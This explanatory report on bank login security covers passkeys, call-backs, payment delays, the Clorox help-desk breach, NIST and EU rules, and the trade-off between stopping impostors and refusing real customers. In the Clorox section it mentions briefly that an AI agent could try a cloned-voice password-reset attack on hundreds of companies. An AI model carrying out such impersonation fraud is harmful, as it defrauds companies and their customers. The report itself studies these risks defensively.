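Even the weak check in the last row helps more than another accurate judge of resemblance, though almost nobody would buy it on its test results. The bank can tell which kind of check a product is by running it on red-team attempts that have already beaten the bank's four checks. A product that judges resemblance will miss about nine in ten of these attempts, while one that checks something unrelated to imitation will miss about one in ten. Ten attempts by different teams would usually be enough to tell the two kinds apart.

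### Keys held on a device

A passkey is a login method that uses a secret key stored on the customer's phone or computer. During setup, the device generates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and sends the other, the public key, to the bank. At each login, the bank sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the bank uses the public key to confirm the signature. The customer unlocks the private key with a PIN, fingerprint or face, which the device checks itself.

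An impostor who can copy the customer's voice and face perfectly still can't produce the signature without the key. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature that a fake site collects won't work on the real one. Passwords and one-time codes lack this protection because a customer can type them into a fake page. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies both as not phishing-resistant.

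In *Has AI killed authentication?*, Nolte reports that one large digital bank cut fraud by 99.23% using device keys and biometrics. Nolte runs Entersekt, which sells the system, and doesn't say what period the figure covers, how much fraud there was before, or whether criminals moved to other routes. The way device keys work is a better reason to trust them than this figure.

A thief can still steal an unlocked phone or persuade the customer to approve a payment. These failures don't depend much on imitation, so they should rarely coincide with misses by the bank's other checks. Malicious software on the phone is a greater concern because it might both misuse the key and feed false video and typing data to those checks.

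Some passkeys stay on one device, while others synchronise through the customer's account with a technology company. NIST's *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now cover synchronised passkeys. Synchronised passkeys make a lost phone less of a problem, but anyone who takes over the account may get the key, so the bank's security depends partly on how the technology company handles account recovery.

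### Call-backs and second approvers

In a call-back, an employee hangs up and calls the customer on a number the bank already has. A cloned voice doesn't help an impostor answer that phone. The Arup fraud supports the idea, since it came to light when the employee contacted head office, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often call-backs would miss a fraud.

The weak point is the phone number, because a criminal who persuades a phone company to move it to another SIM card will receive the bank's call. NIST recommends that services consider warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or number transfer, before sending a code by phone. It also treats changing the registered number as seriously as adding a new login device. A bank could apply both rules to call-backs, and also ring the old number for a few weeks after any change.

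Call-backs also teach customers to expect calls from their bank, which helps criminals who pose as the bank. The bank can reduce this risk by asking customers to ring the number printed on their card.

A second approver adds protection only by using separate evidence. Suppose the first employee accepts 30% of fake payment requests. If the approver trusts the first employee's judgement, as Fideuram's finance director trusted the chairman's, that 30% still gets through. If the approver contacts the supposed requester separately, and this check misses 10% of the fakes the first employee accepted, 3% of all fake requests get through.

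Approvers can also become careless. NIST no longer accepts a login method in which the customer compares two codes and taps to approve. Attackers had sent people repeated requests until someone approved one to stop the interruptions. The customer must now transfer a code from one device to the other. Similarly, a company could require its approver to get the amount and account number directly from the requester and type them in.

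### Limits, delays and visits

A payment limit caps what a successful impostor can take, no matter how often the checks fail together. A delay gives the customer or the bank time to notice the fraud.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation, which is close to final adoption, uses both. The agreed text is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Customers will be able to set their own spending limits. If someone raises a limit remotely, the increase will by default take effect only after four hours, and the bank must notify the customer immediately. The same delay applies when someone remotely activates a banking app on an existing customer's account. Customers can shorten the delay or opt out, but that change is also delayed, so an impostor can't switch the delay off immediately.

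If 60% of the imaginary bank's customers saw the notice and stopped the fraud in time, the joint miss rate would fall from 6.6% to 2.6%. The benefit would be smaller if impostors struck at night, or had already changed the contact details so that the notice went to them. Customers who had opted out earlier would get no benefit.

Some credit transfers already require a check that the recipient's name matches the account number, and the regulation also extends this check to all of them. The check can warn a customer who is about to pay the wrong person, but it does little against an impostor who controls the customer's account, because the impostor can enter the true name of the receiving account's holder.

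A branch visit lets the bank control the camera and rules out a live face swap. It also takes a criminal's time and adds a risk of arrest, and an AI agent can't do it alone. But the employee still has to compare a face with a document, which a criminal may have forged using their own photograph. A local accomplice can also go in the criminal's place, as happened when Americans took drug tests for remote workers overseas. The regulation waives the four-hour delay for apps the bank activates on its premises, so a successful impostor there would get immediate access.

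### When the customer loses the key

Suppose the bank adds a device key as its fifth check, which should lower its joint miss rate to 0.66%. A customer who loses the key can register a new one by phone after passing the voice check and the knowledge questions. In the mixture, 11.9% of impostors beat both. If the new key then gives full access, the bank has paid for a fifth check but opened a route that is weaker than its original four. Requiring all four on the recovery route would lower that route's miss rate to 6.6%, but the key would still add nothing against an impostor who claimed to have lost it.

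Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, described this kind of failure in a lawsuit it filed in July 2025. It accused Cognizant, which ran its help desk, of giving attackers access in an August 2023 cyberattack. The Record, a security news site, reports that Clorox had told the help desk to use a verification and password-reset tool, or to ask for the employee's username and manager's name if the tool was unavailable.

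According to the lawsuit, a caller asked for a new password to Okta, Clorox's login system. The help-desk worker told the caller to connect to the company's private network first, and the caller claimed not to have that password either. The worker then reset both "without any further questioning or identity verification". SecurityWeek reports that, over several calls, staff also reset the caller's multi-factor authentication, the extra proof required besides a password.

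These are Clorox's allegations. Cognizant replied that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

If Clorox's account is right, the password and the extra proof were separate checks at login, but a single failure at the help desk defeated both. Following the backup procedure might not have helped much, because a manager's name is often easy to find online and a username may be just the first part of an email address. Clorox stresses that the caller used no sophisticated technique. With a cloned voice, the same attack might also work on staff who know the employee, and an AI agent could try it on hundreds of companies.

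The attackers then changed the phone numbers that received login codes, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. A call-back to a changed number would have reached the attackers. Clorox had to pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks, and is seeking $380 million in damages.

The imaginary bank's simplest improvement would be to have each customer register two keys at the start, perhaps one on a phone and one on a hardware device kept at home. Customers who lost one key would then rarely need account recovery. For those who lost both, the bank could require a branch visit, or wait several days after sending notices to every old phone number and address.

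A payment limit after recovery has to be very low to deter impostors as well as the full set of checks does. If the bank normally limits transfers to $1,000, an impostor who faces all five checks can expect to take about $6.60 per attempt. To keep the expected take that low through phone recovery, the bank would have to limit transfers there to about $55, which a real customer who had just lost a phone could hardly manage on.

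### What NIST requires

The US guidelines restrict several of the methods that impostors find easiest to beat, but the exact wording matters. NIST's authentication requirements forbid services to prompt customers to use knowledge questions "when choosing passwords", and give the name of a first pet as an example. A separate rule forbids password hints that a stranger could see.

NIST allows a biometric to unlock a phone-based authenticator, so an impostor with a copied face also needs the phone. The customer must present the biometric or a password each time, and the system must erase the sample immediately afterwards. The 2025 revision also added controls against injection attacks and forged media, according to NIST's summary of the changes.

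Other parts of the guidelines still allow common causes of failure. Two channels that end on the same phone can count as separate if the phone doesn't leak information between them without the customer's participation. An attacker who controls the phone's software could break that condition without the bank knowing. NIST also bans emailed login codes but allows emailed recovery codes. An email account that is too weak for an ordinary login can therefore still help replace a lost key.

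### What European law means by independence

European law already requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, and the new regulation keeps the basic rule. The customer must provide at least two elements, each of which is something only the customer knows (knowledge), something only the customer has (possession) or something the customer is (inherence). The elements must also be independent, which in the Council of the EU's text means that breaching one "does not compromise the reliability of the others".

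Two checks can meet this test without being statistically independent. Cloning a customer's voice does not damage the face check, so on a narrow reading the two checks are independent. Yet in the mixture, the face check misses 41% of the impostors who have beaten the voice check, compared with 10% of all impostors. A regulator could read "reliability" more broadly and decide that the checks fail the test.

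The interpretation will matter more under the new regulation. As a rule, the two elements must come from different categories, but a bank will be able to use two inherence elements if it first shows its national regulator that their independence "is at all times fully preserved" and that security remains high. Inherence covers behaviour as well as bodily features, so a bank might propose a voice and a face, or a face and a typing pattern, all of which are checked by resemblance. The European Banking Authority (EBA) must publish guidelines within 18 months of the regulation's entry into force on how to assess independence in such cases. It could ask banks to attack both checks in the same attempts, using fakes of the same person, and report the joint miss rate.

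Telephone orders are exempt from strong authentication. The bank must still carry out security checks that allow "a form of authentication", but the checks don't need two independent elements. A bank that protects its app with a device key could therefore accept phone orders with much weaker checks and still comply.

The regulation isn't law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December and that Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December. Most of the rules would then apply 21 months after entry into force, probably in late 2028.

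None of the regulation's articles on authentication, transaction monitoring or fraud reporting requires banks to measure a joint miss rate. Banks must report fraud statistics for different means of payment, including refunds. In the United States, the NIST requirements for passwords and phone-based codes don't include a joint rate either, and for identity proofing NIST recommends counting failures at each step separately. The imaginary bank could meet all these provisions without knowing whether its joint miss rate was 0.2% or 6.6%.

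The new European liability rules may do more to encourage measurement. If a customer denies authorising a payment, a record that it passed strong authentication won't necessarily prove that the customer authorised it, and the bank will have to provide supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence by the customer. A bank must also refund consumers tricked by someone posing as that bank, unless it has good reason to suspect the consumer of fraud or gross negligence. The Portugal Brief notes that this refund doesn't cover scams in which the caller poses as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser.

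### Turning away real customers

Every added check also rejects some legitimate customers. If the bank's four checks each wrongly reject 2% of them, and these errors are independent, 7.8% of legitimate customers fail at least one check. A fifth check with the same error rate raises that to 9.6%. The checks might also interact and reject customers whom no single check would reject, as the combined AI safeguards did with harmless requests.

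Real customers vastly outnumber impostors. If 1 in 1,000 of the bank's sessions is an attack, then in a million sessions the four checks stop about 934 attacks and refuse about 77,500 real customers, or about 83 customers for every attack stopped.

If the same customers wrongly fail every check, the bank refuses only 2% of customers instead of 7.8%, but those people may never get in. For example, a stroke can change a person's voice, face and typing at once. These customers will depend on the recovery route, so the bank can't make that route very demanding without shutting them out.

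If everyone could retry a failed check once, and each retry were independent of the first attempt, the share of real customers refused would fall from 7.8% to about 0.16%. But impostors could retry too, and the joint miss rate would rise from 6.6% to 9.7%. The actual drop in refusals would probably be smaller, since someone who fails a face check in a dim room will often fail it again.

### Customers without suitable devices

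Device keys exclude customers who don't have a suitable device or can't use one. According to the agreed EU text, strong authentication has already made online payments impossible for some people. The new regulation will require banks to offer all customers, including older and disabled people, at least one suitable method free of charge. Banks won't have to provide a device, but they also won't be allowed to make authentication depend on owning a smartphone unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service.

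Each alternative way to prove identity is another route that an impostor might choose. If the imaginary bank offers voice and questions to everyone because 3% of customers have no smartphone, it also weakens the accounts of the other 97%. It could instead offer them only to customers who ask, and give those customers lower limits or a call-back. A free hardware key would be better for people able to use one, because it doesn't rely on resemblance to the customer.

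Families and carers often share phones, and NIST advises public services not to stop several people from registering the same device. Services may cap the number of accounts on each device to prevent large-scale fraud. Sharing gives access to some people who would otherwise have none, but it also means that one stolen phone can threaten several accounts.

### Privacy and the choice of checks

Checks based on resemblance require the bank to keep voice samples, photographs or records of behaviour for comparison. A thief who steals these can use them to imitate the customer elsewhere, and Nolte points out that people can't reset their voices as they can their passwords. A device key exposes much less, since the bank stores only the public key, which a thief can't use to sign in.

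The new European rules let banks use customers' typical behaviour to detect fraud, but don't let them share those behavioural profiles with one another. Banks may keep monitoring data only as long as they need it, and never for more than five years after the customer leaves. Under these limits, banks can still exchange counts of joint failures.

The bank can intrude less on customers' privacy and wrongly refuse fewer of them by replacing old checks instead of keeping them all. The table is based on three assumptions: the device key misses 10% of each group of impostors, each check wrongly rejects 2% of customers independently of the others, and there is no weaker recovery route.

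| Checks in use | Joint miss rate | Real customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, face, questions, behaviour | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| The same four and a device key | 0.66% | 9.6% |
| Voice, face, behaviour and a device key | 0.73% | 7.8% |
| Voice, behaviour and a device key | 1.0% | 5.9% |

Once the bank has the key, the questions stop very few additional impostors, and dropping them brings refusals back to their original level. If the bank also drops the face check, it lets through another 0.3% of impostors but refuses about 2% fewer customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the average fraud costs the bank and how many refused customers give up or need help from staff.
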